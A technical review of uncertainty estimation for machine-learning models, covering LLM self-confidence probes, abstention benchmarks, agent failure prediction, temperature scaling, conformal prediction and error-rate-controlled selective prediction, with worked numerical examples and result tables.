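A model could learn to predict its own errors by learning which topics it is bad at, or by learning to report how undecided it is between possible answers. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) separated the two using multiple-choice questions and ten fairly small open models. Before answering, each model had to predict the probability it would give to the right option. The researchers trained a linear probe on the model's output activations together with small adapters inside the model.

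They compared the predictions with the models' actual accuracy and with their consistency, defined for a question with $M$ options as

$$1-\frac{H}{\ln M}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities of the options. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its accuracy on that question is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88. A confidence that tracks accuracy would flag this error, and one that tracks consistency would miss it.

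Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on topics that the training questions did not cover, but this correlation depended on how different the new topics were. For Qwen3.5-9B on arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, the predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions about new specialties, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency.

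On those medical questions, the trained confidence never fell below 25%, the chance level with four options. On many of them, Qwen3.5-9B almost always chose the same wrong option, so its true accuracy was close to zero, but the probe did not indicate this.

When models were trained on arithmetic, their predicted confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine questions. Yax and colleagues also compared individual questions and found that the less a test question resembled the training questions, the closer the predicted confidence was to consistency. The models learned to track consistency early in training and did so on every dataset, but they learned to track accuracy later and only on questions similar to the training questions.

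Yax and colleagues suggest that this may be unavoidable, because a network can encode a false claim as firmly as a true one, with nothing inside it to distinguish the two. Their study doesn't settle the question for larger models, models that reason before answering, or free-text answers. For multiple-choice questions on unfamiliar topics, it suggests that a developer could get much of the same information from the probabilities the model assigns to the options, without any training.

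### Declining to answer

Models can also decline to answer when they are uncertain. AA-Omniscience, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, tests this with 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main index, which runs from −100 to 100, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

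Suppose one model gets 50% of questions right and 40% wrong, another gets 40% right and 15% wrong, and both decline the rest. The first has an index of 10 (50 − 40) and the second an index of 25 (40 − 15), although the first answers more questions correctly.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of questions answered wrongly out of all those the model did not get right. A model that answers every question and gets 90% right has a rate of 100%, because it answered the other 10% wrongly instead of declining, while a model that always declines has a rate of 0%. The rate does not rank a model's answers by how likely they are to be wrong, so a user who wants a stricter or looser threshold for accepting answers needs a separate confidence score.

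### Agents that predict their own failure

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, for example by searching an online shop and clicking on products. At each step, a supervisor may want to know whether the attempt will succeed. A step is rarely right or wrong by itself, since many routes lead to the goal. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) therefore trained agents based on Qwen2.5-7B to state, at every step, the probability that the attempt will succeed. The reward for a stated confidence $c$ is $1-(c-Y)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise.

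The first experiments used recorded attempts in three simulated environments. The table compares the agent's confidence with a simple predictor that uses only the step number and the length of the agent's output.

| Environment | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | Step number and output length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
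| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The simple predictor beats the trained agent in two of the three environments. Successful attempts tend to end early, so a late step probably belongs to a failed attempt. But the agent did learn more than this. After Hathidara removed the part of its confidence that step number and output length could explain, what remained still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, compared with 0.48 to 0.53 before training.

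Training also made token probabilities less useful for predicting failure. Before training, average token entropy predicted failure better than the agent's stated confidence did in all three environments. After training, the AUROC of entropy was 0.40 in TextWorld and 0.43 in WebShop, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so entropy tended to be lower in failed attempts than in successful ones.

In further experiments, the agent learned from its own live attempts in ALFWorld. Hathidara looked only at the first three steps, where the step number is almost no help in predicting success. The AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the reward. Among the most confident tenth of these early steps, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, compared with a success rate of about 20% across all attempts. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and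 0.12, but mostly because the agent learned that success was rare.

A high AUROC could mean that the agent recognises hard tasks, or that it recognises when an attempt is going badly. To separate these, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. The AUROC was 0.61 before training and 0.59 to 0.66 after, with no clear improvement. Only 15 to 20 tasks had both successes and failures, so the test could have missed a modest gain. The agent had mainly become better at recognising hard tasks, which it did from its first step, before receiving any feedback. Such a score can help a supervisor decide which tasks to give to a person from the start, but not when to stop an attempt and try again.

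The results were somewhat better in TextWorld, where training improved the comparison between attempts at the same task by 0.07 over the first three steps. The improvement disappeared when Hathidara counted all the steps.

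## Correcting the estimates on held-out data

Many of the estimates described so far have the wrong scale. Softmax confidence is usually too high, and a spread learned from training errors is usually too small. A developer can correct this without retraining the model by comparing the estimates with the outcomes in a calibration set, a set of labelled cases kept out of training. The simplest corrections apply one rule to every estimate, so they can make the numbers accurate on average but add almost no information about which predictions are wrong.

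### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Platt scaling is for classifiers with two classes. If $z$ is the logit for "yes", the corrected probability of "yes" is

$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

The developer chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimize log loss on the calibration set. With $a=0.5$ and $b=0$, a logit of 3 gives a probability of 0.82 instead of 0.95. The shift $b$ moves all the probabilities towards "yes" or towards "no". This helps when "yes" is rarer in use than in training, but it can flip a prediction that was close to 50%.

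Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, simplified this method and extended it to any number of classes. Their version, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j/T}}$$

Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 0.94 at a temperature of 1 and 0.74 at a temperature of 2. Dividing the logits by a positive temperature doesn't change which one is largest, so the predicted class stays the same.

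Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with several more flexible corrections. Histogram binning sorts cases into bins by confidence and replaces each case's confidence with the accuracy in its bin. Matrix scaling multiplies the logits by a full matrix and adds a shift for each class. The table gives the expected calibration error with 15 bins.

| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Histogram binning | Matrix scaling |
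|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.6% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.5% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 25.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.5% | 1.9% | 4.4% | did not converge |
| Reuters news articles, small text network | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 1.6% |

Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, removed most of the calibration error wherever that error was large. Matrix scaling made calibration worse on CIFAR-100 because it overfits when it has to learn 10,100 numbers from 5,000 calibration images.

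Fitting the temperature is easy. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that there is exactly one best temperature as long as the classifier gets at least one calibration case wrong. If it gets every case right, log loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, and all confidences go to 100%. This can easily happen with an accurate model and a small calibration set. For example, a classifier that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of making no errors on 100 cases. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, so that the correction can never raise the confidence.

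They also show that the method works on a model that outputs only probabilities. Raising each class probability to the power $1/T$ and then dividing by the sum of the raised values gives the same result as dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax.

### What rescaling does to the ranking

With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change how a model ranks its predictions. If $m$ is the gap between the two logits, the confidence is

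$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-m/T}}$$

which increases with $m$ at any temperature. The prediction with the larger gap therefore always has the higher confidence, and the error AUROC stays exactly the same.

With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change how predictions rank by confidence. At a temperature of 1, logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.94, and logits of 4, 1.5 and −6 give 0.92. At a temperature of 2, the first falls to 0.74 and the second only to 0.77. The first falls further because both of its other classes gain substantial probability as the temperature rises, while only one does in the second.

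Such swaps could improve or worsen the ranking, but the fitting isn't designed to improve it, and the effect on the ranking was small in Rabanser and Papernot's experiments. If a model is as confident about its errors as about its correct answers, rescaling will mostly lower its confidence in both.

A single temperature also corrects only the average error in confidence. Suppose a classifier is overconfident on dense breasts and underconfident on fatty ones. The best overall temperature may be close to 1, which leaves both faults in place. Several researchers have trained a small network to set the temperature for each input. This can change how predictions rank by confidence, even with two classes. But the network, like any second model trained on the first one's errors, needs enough errors to learn from.

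### Recalibrating the spread of a predicted quantity

For a model that predicts a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each case, the equivalent of a temperature is a factor $s$ that multiplies every standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve, log loss on the $n$ calibration cases is lowest at

$$s^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(y_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

The earlier network learned a standard deviation of 0.5 mm but was typically off by 2 mm on new scans, so $s$ would be 4, and the 95% intervals would widen from ±1 mm to ±4 mm. The order of the predicted spreads stays the same.

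If the errors don't follow a bell curve, the developer can correct the percentiles instead. For each calibration case, the program finds the percentile of the predicted distribution where the true value fell. With perfect calibration, 5% of true values would fall below the predicted 5th percentile, 10% below the 10th, and so on. Suppose 5% actually fall below the predicted 1st percentile and 95% below the predicted 98th. The range between those two predicted percentiles then becomes the 90% interval.

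Dheur (2025), in *Distribution-Free and Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty in Probabilistic Machine Learning*, compared corrections of this kind with penalties that encourage calibration during training. In a large study of regression networks, the corrections made after training consistently gave better calibration but typically worsened log loss. Including the recalibration step in training improved the log loss and kept the calibration. Dheur also proved that recalibration is linked to conformal prediction and has a similar guarantee for finite samples.

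### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction builds intervals or sets with a guaranteed average coverage. The most common version is split conformal prediction:

1. The developer trains the model on one part of the data and keeps the rest as the calibration set.
2. For each calibration case, the program computes the size of the error, $|y-\hat y|$, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest.
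3. For $n$ calibration cases and a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, it selects the error in place $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up.
4. The interval for a new case is the prediction plus or minus that error.

With 99 calibration errors and a target of 90%, the half-width of every interval is the 90th smallest error, because $0.9\times(99+1)=90$. If that error is 3.1 mm, a prediction of 14 mm gets an interval from 10.9 to 17.1 mm.

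This works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked from smallest to largest. The interval contains the true value when the new error is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. This happens when the new error takes one of the first 90 places, which has a 90% chance.

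Nothing in this argument depends on how good the model is. A bad model has larger errors and gets wider intervals, but the coverage is the same. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, state the guarantee with an upper limit, which holds if no two errors are equal:

$$1-\alpha\;\le\;P(\text{interval contains } y)\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The argument holds only if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Random draws from one population are exchangeable, but successive days of weather are not, nor are scans from an old scanner followed by one from a new scanner. The developer must also choose the model before looking at the calibration errors, because if a model is chosen for its small calibration errors, those errors will tend to be smaller than its errors on new cases.

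A 90% target requires at least nine calibration cases. With nine, the half-width is the largest of the nine errors. With eight, the formula requires the ninth smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the interval has to be infinite. The 90% is an average over the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn, and the coverage from a single set can be higher or lower. The standard deviation of that coverage is about 3 percentage points with 99 cases and about 1 point with 1,000.

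A classifier requires a different measure of error, such as 1 minus the probability it gives the true class. Suppose the 90th smallest of 99 such values is 0.85. The prediction set for a new image then contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. Probabilities of 0.55 for a cyst, 0.30 for a fibroadenoma and 0.10 for cancer give the set "cyst or fibroadenoma". The size of the set is a rough uncertainty score, but it comes entirely from probabilities the classifier had already computed.

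### What average coverage leaves open

A 90% coverage guarantee can hold when the intervals cover 97% of the easy nine tenths of cases and 27% of the hard tenth, since $0.9\times0.97+0.1\times0.27=0.90$. Split conformal prediction would produce these rates if the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 mm for easy cases and 6.3 mm for hard ones. Every interval would be the prediction ±2.2 mm, which is wider than necessary for most easy cases and far too narrow for the hard ones. Because all the intervals have the same width, they also can't show which predictions to distrust.

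Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give a medical example in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. A doctor's 95% intervals for the effect of a drug could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still have 95% coverage overall, if coverage among older patients is high enough.

Ideally, the coverage would be 90% for each individual input. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier proof that no method can guarantee this for every possible distribution of the data unless its intervals have infinite expected length. The result applies to inputs with continuous features, such as a precise blood pressure reading. The calibration set will almost certainly contain no patient with exactly the same reading as the new one. If patients with a reading of exactly 131.724 had outcomes quite unlike everyone else's, the calibration data wouldn't show it, so a method that has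 to be right either way must allow for any outcome.

The proof doesn't apply to inputs that recur, such as the answer to a single yes-or-no question, because the calibration set then contains cases with the same input. It also doesn't apply if outcomes change smoothly with the input, which is often reasonable to assume. Similar patients are then informative about the new one, and coverage for each input can approach the target as the data grow, but this guarantee holds only to the extent that outcomes do change smoothly.

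A weaker requirement is nearly as hard to meet. Suppose a hospital wants 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of its patients, however anyone defines the group. It can simply aim for 99.5% coverage overall. At most 0.5% of patients then have an interval that misses the true value, and even if they all belong to one group that makes up a tenth of patients, only 5% of that group is affected. These intervals are 43% wider than 95% intervals if the errors follow a bell curve, and can be much wider still if the errors have heavier tails. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better, because with limited data nobody can rule out that the misses all fall into some oddly defined group.

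*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for intervals that only have to contain the average or median outcome for a given input. The methods below are therefore either less precise, because they look at groups instead of single inputs, or have a weaker guarantee.

### Coverage within chosen groups

If the developer names the groups in advance, the program can run split conformal prediction separately in each group, and the original argument applies within each one. In the example with easy and hard cases, the half-widths would be about 1.6 mm and 10.4 mm, and both groups would have 90% coverage. The average half-width would rise only from 2.2 to 2.5 mm.

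Each group needs its own calibration cases, which limits how fine the groups can be. The groups must also be identifiable from the input, so "scans of dense breasts" can be a group but "scans the model gets badly wrong" can't.

For overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues compute a half-width for each group and use the largest among the groups the new patient belongs to. This works well for a simple family of groups, such as all patients within some distance of a given patient, if there are many calibration cases for each feature. They show that, under a slightly stricter version of the guarantee, the method can't improve on the 99.5% solution when there are more than twice as many features as cases, because the family of groups is then too flexible.

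### Intervals that adapt to the input

Conformalized quantile regression starts from a model that already predicts different widths for different inputs. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out, a developer can turn almost any regression model into one of these by training it with the quantile loss. The model predicts a lower end $\hat l(x)$ and an upper end $\hat u(x)$, and the calibration step measures how far each true value lies outside this interval:

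$$E_i=\max\{\hat l(x_i)-y_i,\;\; y_i-\hat u(x_i)\}$$

If the interval is 10 to 18 mm and the true diameter is 19 mm, $E$ is 1. If the true diameter is 15 mm, $E$ is −3, because the diameter is 3 mm inside the nearer end. The program then takes the 90th smallest of 99 values of $E$ and moves both ends of every interval outwards by that amount, or inwards if it is negative. The average guarantee holds for the same reason as before.

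Romano and colleagues tested this on simulated data whose noise varied strongly with the input, using decision-tree models and a 90% coverage target. All three methods in the table had coverage between 91% and 92%.

| Method | Average width |
|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | 2.91 |
| Split conformal prediction with errors rescaled by a predicted error size | 2.86 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 1.99 |

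The intervals are a third shorter at the same coverage, so their widths match the noise better. This improvement comes from the quantile model, because the conformal step adds the same amount to every interval and doesn't change their order by width. If the quantile model gives a hard case one of the narrowest intervals, that interval will still be one of the narrowest after the correction.

By default, the misses may all be on one side. For instance, every true diameter that falls outside its interval may be above it. Romano and colleagues also describe a version that corrects the two ends of the interval separately and limits the misses on each side, which matters when underestimating a tumour is worse than overestimating it.

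### When the new data differ from the calibration data

Sometimes the developer knows how the inputs will change. Suppose 20% of the calibration patients have dense breasts, but 40% of the patients at a new hospital do. If the relation between scans and outcomes is the same in both places, the developer can weight each calibration error by that kind of patient's share at the new hospital divided by its share in the calibration data. The weight is $40/20=2$ for patients with dense breasts and $60/80=0.75$ for the rest. The program then finds the smallest half-width that covers errors carrying at least 90% of the total weight. This total includes the new patient's own weight, which is assigned to an infinitely large error.

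With the exact weights, the average guarantee holds at the new hospital. Because the weights are uneven, 100 weighted cases in this example give about as much information as 80 unweighted ones, and the loss grows quickly if the two populations have little overlap. The developer usually has to estimate the weights, which makes the coverage approximate. Weights on the inputs also can't correct for a new treatment that changes outcomes for patients with the same scan.

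Errors on successive days of a time series tend to be similar, so they are not exchangeable. Lee, Xu and Xie (2026), in *Flow-Based Conformal Prediction for Multi-Dimensional Time Series*, train a flow model to turn random noise into forecast errors, given the recent past. The model maps a ball that contains 95% of the noise to a region that should contain 95% of the errors. On wind, traffic and solar data, these regions were significantly smaller than those of earlier conformal methods and still reached the target coverage.

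Lee and colleagues describe their average coverage as exact, but their proof assumes that the flow model has learned the distribution of the errors accurately enough. They take the radius of the ball from the noise distribution, not from a count of held-out errors. The guarantee is therefore much weaker than that of split conformal prediction, which holds for any model, however inaccurate.

### Regions built from generative models

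When a model predicts several numbers, such as the coordinates where a taxi ride will end, the interval becomes a region. If passengers usually go either to the airport or to the city centre, a fixed shape like an ellipse wastes space on the unlikely destinations between them. Samples from a conditional generative model indicate where the likely outcomes are.

Probabilistic conformal prediction uses these samples directly. For each calibration case, the program draws a set of samples and measures the distance from the true outcome to the nearest one. With 99 cases and a 90% target, the 90th smallest distance becomes the radius. The region for a new input consists of all points within that radius of at least one sample drawn for that input. The guarantee of 90% coverage on average holds even if the samples are poor.

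Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object in *Conformal Prediction for Generative Models via Adaptive Cluster-Based Density Estimation* that one stray sample adds a whole ball to the region, and that a region of many scattered pieces is hard to use. For example, a wind farm operator can plan more easily for speeds of 10 to 20 metres per second than for four separate ranges with tiny gaps between them. Yang, Zhu and colleagues' method, CP4Gen, sorts the samples into clusters and covers each cluster with an ellipsoid of calibrated size. They report smaller and simpler regions than with balls, in tests that included climate models.

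*TRACE* (Fang, Tan and Huang, 2026) tests whether a candidate outcome belongs in the region without using samples. It mixes the candidate with noise at 15 points along the path from noise to candidate, with eight noise draws at each, and measures how far a flow-matching network's velocities are from those that would lead to the candidate. Plausible outcomes have small discrepancies, and the calibration set determines how large a discrepancy is acceptable. Using the same 120 noise draws for every candidate and every case keeps the guarantee exact.

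In their first experiments, Fang and colleagues simulated outcomes in the shape of a spiral or a six-armed pinwheel. The harder versions added five irrelevant inputs to the two that mattered. Average coverage was close to 90% for every method, so the comparison is between the areas of their regions.

| Method | Spiral, 2 inputs | Pinwheel, 2 inputs | Spiral, 7 inputs | Pinwheel, 7 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
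| TRACE with flow matching | 20.6 | 29.2 | 25.1 | 42.1 |
| Balls around samples | 18.9 | 37.4 | 34.9 | 49.2 |
| Likelihood from an invertible network | 12.5 | 28.9 | 64.8 | 82.3 |
| Ellipsoids | 63.4 | 58.7 | 77.7 | 75.6 |

TRACE had the smallest regions on seven of nine datasets, including all five real ones. On one of the other two, the simple spiral, its region was 65% larger than the best one. The results there hardly varied between runs, so TRACE wasn't statistically competitive on that dataset, though Fang and colleagues say it was on both.

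Small regions with the right average coverage can still miss the true outcome for a particular input. For example, when the samples for an unfamiliar input cluster around a wrong outcome, the balls around them form a small region in the wrong place. The calibration step can't correct this because it sets one radius for all inputs.

### How close the new methods come to per-input coverage

Tian and Shen (2026), in *Generative Score Inference for Multimodal Data*, train a diffusion model on the calibration set to generate plausible error sizes, rather than outcomes, for a given input. For a new input, they draw 1,000 error sizes and use the 90th percentile as the interval's half-width. A final adjustment on further held-out cases brings the average coverage back to 90%. The diffusion model learns from held-out errors which inputs the first model predicts badly, so the method can change the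 ranking of the predictions.

One paper approximated per-input coverage by sorting the inputs of five datasets into ten clusters and reporting the coverage in the worst cluster. Its comparison includes CUQR, a 2023 method with the same aim.

| Dataset | Split conformal: width | Worst cluster | CUQR: width | Worst cluster | Generated errors: width | Worst cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 1.24 | 15% | 1.21 | 76% | 0.98 | 80% |
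| Blog popularity | 1.89 | 57% | 1.82 | 67% | 1.66 | 80% |
| Ship propulsion | 1.31 | 78% | 1.26 | 85% | 0.96 | 85% |
| Robot arm | 2.17 | 83% | 2.19 | 85% | 1.82 | 85% |
| Protein properties | 2.42 | 85% | 2.40 | 88% | 2.19 | 88% |

On the medical data, split conformal prediction covered 90% of the true values on average but missed 85% of them in its worst cluster. The new method missed 20% there, still twice the stated rate of 10%, and its intervals were a fifth narrower on average. Tian and Shen copied the results of the two older methods from another paper, so small differences in the table may come from different clusters or data splits, but the improvement on the medical data is too large to come from these alone.

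They also prove that the coverage for a single input is close to the target with high probability. The proof assumes that the diffusion model's distribution of error sizes is close to the true one for that input, so it doesn't contradict the impossibility result. Held-out data can test this assumption for groups of similar inputs but not for one input alone.

Tian and Shen applied the same idea to answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. They defined the error as the difference in meaning between the model's answer and a reference answer, measured it with a text-embedding model, and counted any answer whose error exceeded a fixed threshold as a hallucination. At the false-alarm rates that matter in practice, their method found more hallucinations than semantic entropy did. It also processed the test questions in about a minute, while semantic entropy took four hours because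 it needs ten answers to each question. But the same embedding model provided both the errors the method learned to predict and the test labels. If the embedding model wrongly rates some kinds of correct answer as very different from the reference, the method learns to flag those answers, and the test counts them as hallucinations found.

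## Setting the threshold for acting

To use an uncertainty score, someone has to choose the value above which to withhold predictions. If they know how harmful errors and withheld predictions are, they can calculate this threshold. Otherwise they can set a limit on the error rate and find the threshold by counting errors in a calibration set.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a prediction has a probability $p$ of being wrong. Acting on it then costs $p\,C_{\text{error}}$ on average, where $C_{\text{error}}$ is the cost of a wrong action. Deferral costs $C_{\text{defer}}$ in every case, so acting is cheaper when

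$$p<\frac{C_{\text{defer}}}{C_{\text{error}}}$$

C. K. Chow derived this rule in 1957. If a wrong action costs 100 and a review costs 5, the user should act when $p$ is below 5%. This assumes reviewers are always right. If they get 2% of cases wrong, deferring to them costs $5+0.02\times100=7$ on average, and the threshold rises to 7%.

The probabilities only have to be accurate near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes in which a deferral counts as a fifth as bad as an error. The best rule is to predict "yes" above a probability of 80% and "no" below 20%, and to defer in between. A probability of 88% therefore leads to the same decision as one of 96%.

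Miscalibration changes the confidence threshold a user should set. Suppose all the logits of a two-class network are twice as large as they should be. A prediction with a 95% chance of being right then has a confidence of 99.7%, so the threshold should be 99.7%. A user who sets it at 95% will accept some predictions that have only an 81% chance of being right. Acting on one of those costs 19 on average, almost four times as much as a review.

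The rule also changes when some mistakes are worse than others. The user then has to calculate the expected loss of each possible action and defer if even the lowest is above the loss from deferring. Suppose the loss is 100 for a missed cancer, 10 for a needless biopsy and 5 for a review. If the probability of cancer is $q$, the expected loss is $100q$ for treating a patch as normal and $10(1-q)$ for ordering a biopsy. The best policy is to treat the patch as normal when $q$ is below 5%, order a biopsy when it is above 50%, and send everything else for review. No single cut-off on confidence can produce this policy, because a prediction of cancer is worth acting on even with a 45% chance of being wrong, while a prediction of "normal" is not worth acting on with a 6% chance.

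### Finding the cut-off by counting

Costs are often hard to quantify. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare three goals: the lowest total cost, the highest acceptance rate with the error rate under a limit, and the lowest error rate at a required acceptance rate. They prove that all three lead to the same kind of rule, which accepts predictions whose expected loss is below a cut-off, and that only the cut-off differs. A score that ranks predictions by expected loss is therefore enough, even if its values have no meaning on their own.

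The table shows an invented calibration set of 1,000 cases, of which the model got 75 wrong. The developer chose the six cut-offs in advance. The last column uses a cost of 100 per error and 5 per review.

| Accepted | Wrong | Error rate | 95% upper bound | Error rate among those added | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 3.1% | 1.0% | 4,200 |
| 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 3,800 |
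| 600 | 20 | 3.3% | 4.8% | 6.0% | 4,000 |
| 700 | 28 | 4.0% | 5.4% | 8.0% | 4,300 |
| 800 | 40 | 5.0% | 6.5% | 12.0% | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 75 | 7.5% | 9.0% | 17.5% | 7,500 |

Suppose the limit on the error rate is 5%. The observed rates would allow the developer to accept 800 cases, but the observed rate at any cut-off is partly luck, and the true rate is higher about half the time. The usual remedy is an upper confidence bound. The Clopper–Pearson bound for $w$ errors among $m$ accepted cases is the error rate $R$ at which so few errors would have a probability of only $\delta$, here 5%:

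$$\sum_{i=0}^{w}\binom{m}{i}R^i(1-R)^{m-i}=\delta$$

*COIN* (Wang, Duan et al., 2025) starts with a strict cut-off and loosens it step by step while the bound stays under the limit. In the example this stops at 600 accepted cases. Testing several cut-offs doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the developer stops at the first failure. The final error rate can be too high only if the first cut-off whose true error rate is over the limit passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

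The cheapest cut-off is stricter and accepts only 400 cases. The next 200 cases have an error rate of 6%, so acting on them costs more than reviewing them, but the easier cases keep the average under 5%. A limit on the average can therefore let through individual predictions that are much worse than the limit. Limiting the error probability of each prediction also limits the average. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that accepting only predictions with a calibrated confidence of at least 80% keeps the error rate below 20%.

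When there are few labelled cases, the bound is much higher than the observed rate. These are the bounds for an observed error rate of 2%:

| Accepted calibration cases | 50 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% upper bound | 9.1% | 6.2% | 3.6% | 2.9% | 2.4% |

With no errors, the bound is $1-\delta^{1/m}$. A developer needs 59 accepted cases without an error to get the bound below 5%, and 299 to get it below 1%. The first cut-off in the sequence must accept at least as many cases as the chosen target requires, or the search fails immediately. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound, $w/m+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2m)}$, but it requires 600 cases without an error to get below 5%.

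Some limits are out of reach whatever the amount of data. If the model's overall error rate is $\mu$ and the limit is $\alpha$, even a perfect ranking has to withhold a share of at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

This minimum share comes from withholding only wrong predictions until the limit is met. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, recommends computing it first. A language model with a 24% error rate at finding names in news articles must withhold at least 15.6% of its predictions to meet a 10% limit. In the table above, the minimum is 2.6%, but the developer had to withhold 40%, mostly because the ranking is imperfect.

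### What the guarantees promise

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes an earlier method based on a confidence bound, called selection with guaranteed risk. The developer supplies a classifier, a confidence score, a labelled calibration set, an error limit and an allowed failure probability $\delta$, and a binary search finds the cut-off score. The method guarantees that, for at least a share $1-\delta$ of possible calibration sets, the true error rate among accepted predictions is under the limit.

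*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) offers a promise that holds only on average over calibration sets. The developer defines a loss $L_i$ between 0 and 1 for each of $n$ calibration cases and picks the loosest cut-off with

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(1+\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i\right)\le\alpha$$

The 1 in the brackets is the worst possible loss on the new case. The guarantee requires that a stricter cut-off never raises the loss on any case. A loss of 1 for "accepted and wrong" meets this condition, but the guarantee then limits accepted errors as a share of all cases, including withheld ones. With $\alpha=5\%$, the example allows 49 accepted errors, so the developer could accept 800 cases.

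The error rate among accepted predictions does not meet the monotonicity condition, because it rises when a correct prediction is withheld. *Conformal Risk Control* shows that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the condition with stability, meaning that one additional case changes the resulting loss very little on average. The guarantee then allows the expected loss to exceed its target by some margin. For error rates among accepted predictions, this margin is divided by the acceptance rate, so it is largest when the user accepts few predictions.

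Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, tried to limit that error rate directly. Their rule chooses the loosest cut-off at which $(w+1)/m$ is at most $\alpha$, which gives 700 cases in the example. They claim to prove that the error rate stays under the limit on average, but Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, give an exact counterexample. In it, with 25 calibration cases and a limit of 20%, the true error rate is 20.8%.

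Conformal selection works on a batch of new cases. For each one, the program counts the wrong calibration cases with at least as much confidence, adds 1 and divides by $n+1$ to get the case's value. It then accepts the $k$ most confident of the $N$ new cases, using the largest $k$ for which the $k$th case's value is at most $\alpha k/N$. Suppose a batch of 100 cases resembles the calibration set. The 70th case has a value of $29/1001$, or 2.9%, which is below its limit of $5\%\times70/100=3.5\%$. The 80th has a value of 4.1%, which is above its limit of 4%, so the program accepts between 70 and 80 cases.

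| Method | What it keeps under 5% | When the promise holds | Accepted in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bound | Error rate among accepted predictions | For at least 95% of calibration sets | 60% |
| LEC | Error rate among accepted predictions | Meant to hold on average, but disproved | 70% |
| Conformal selection | Share of wrong predictions among those accepted from a batch | On average over calibration sets and batches | 70% to 80% |
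| Conformal risk control | Accepted errors as a share of all cases | On average over calibration sets | 80% |

Like conformal intervals, these methods all assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. None of them guarantees anything about an individual case or a particular group.

### Acceptance rates in question answering

Wang, Ye and colleagues also propose a replacement for LEC. Its less strict version, SC-D, uses one set of labelled answers to find a cut-off that keeps the error rate safely under the limit, then a second set to determine how far to loosen that cut-off. SC-D caps the number of additional answers so that, even if all of them were wrong, the safety margin of the first cut-off would make up for it on average. The researchers tested four Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters at an error limit of 20%.

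| Questions | LEC: accepted | LEC: errors among accepted | SC-D: accepted | SC-D: errors among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 95–100% | 16–20% | 61–78% | 8–9% |
| ARC-Challenge (multiple choice) | 99.8–99.9% | 5–10% | 93–99.9% | 5–8% |
| TriviaQA (free text) | 35–64% | 20% | 0.4–39% | 9–12% |

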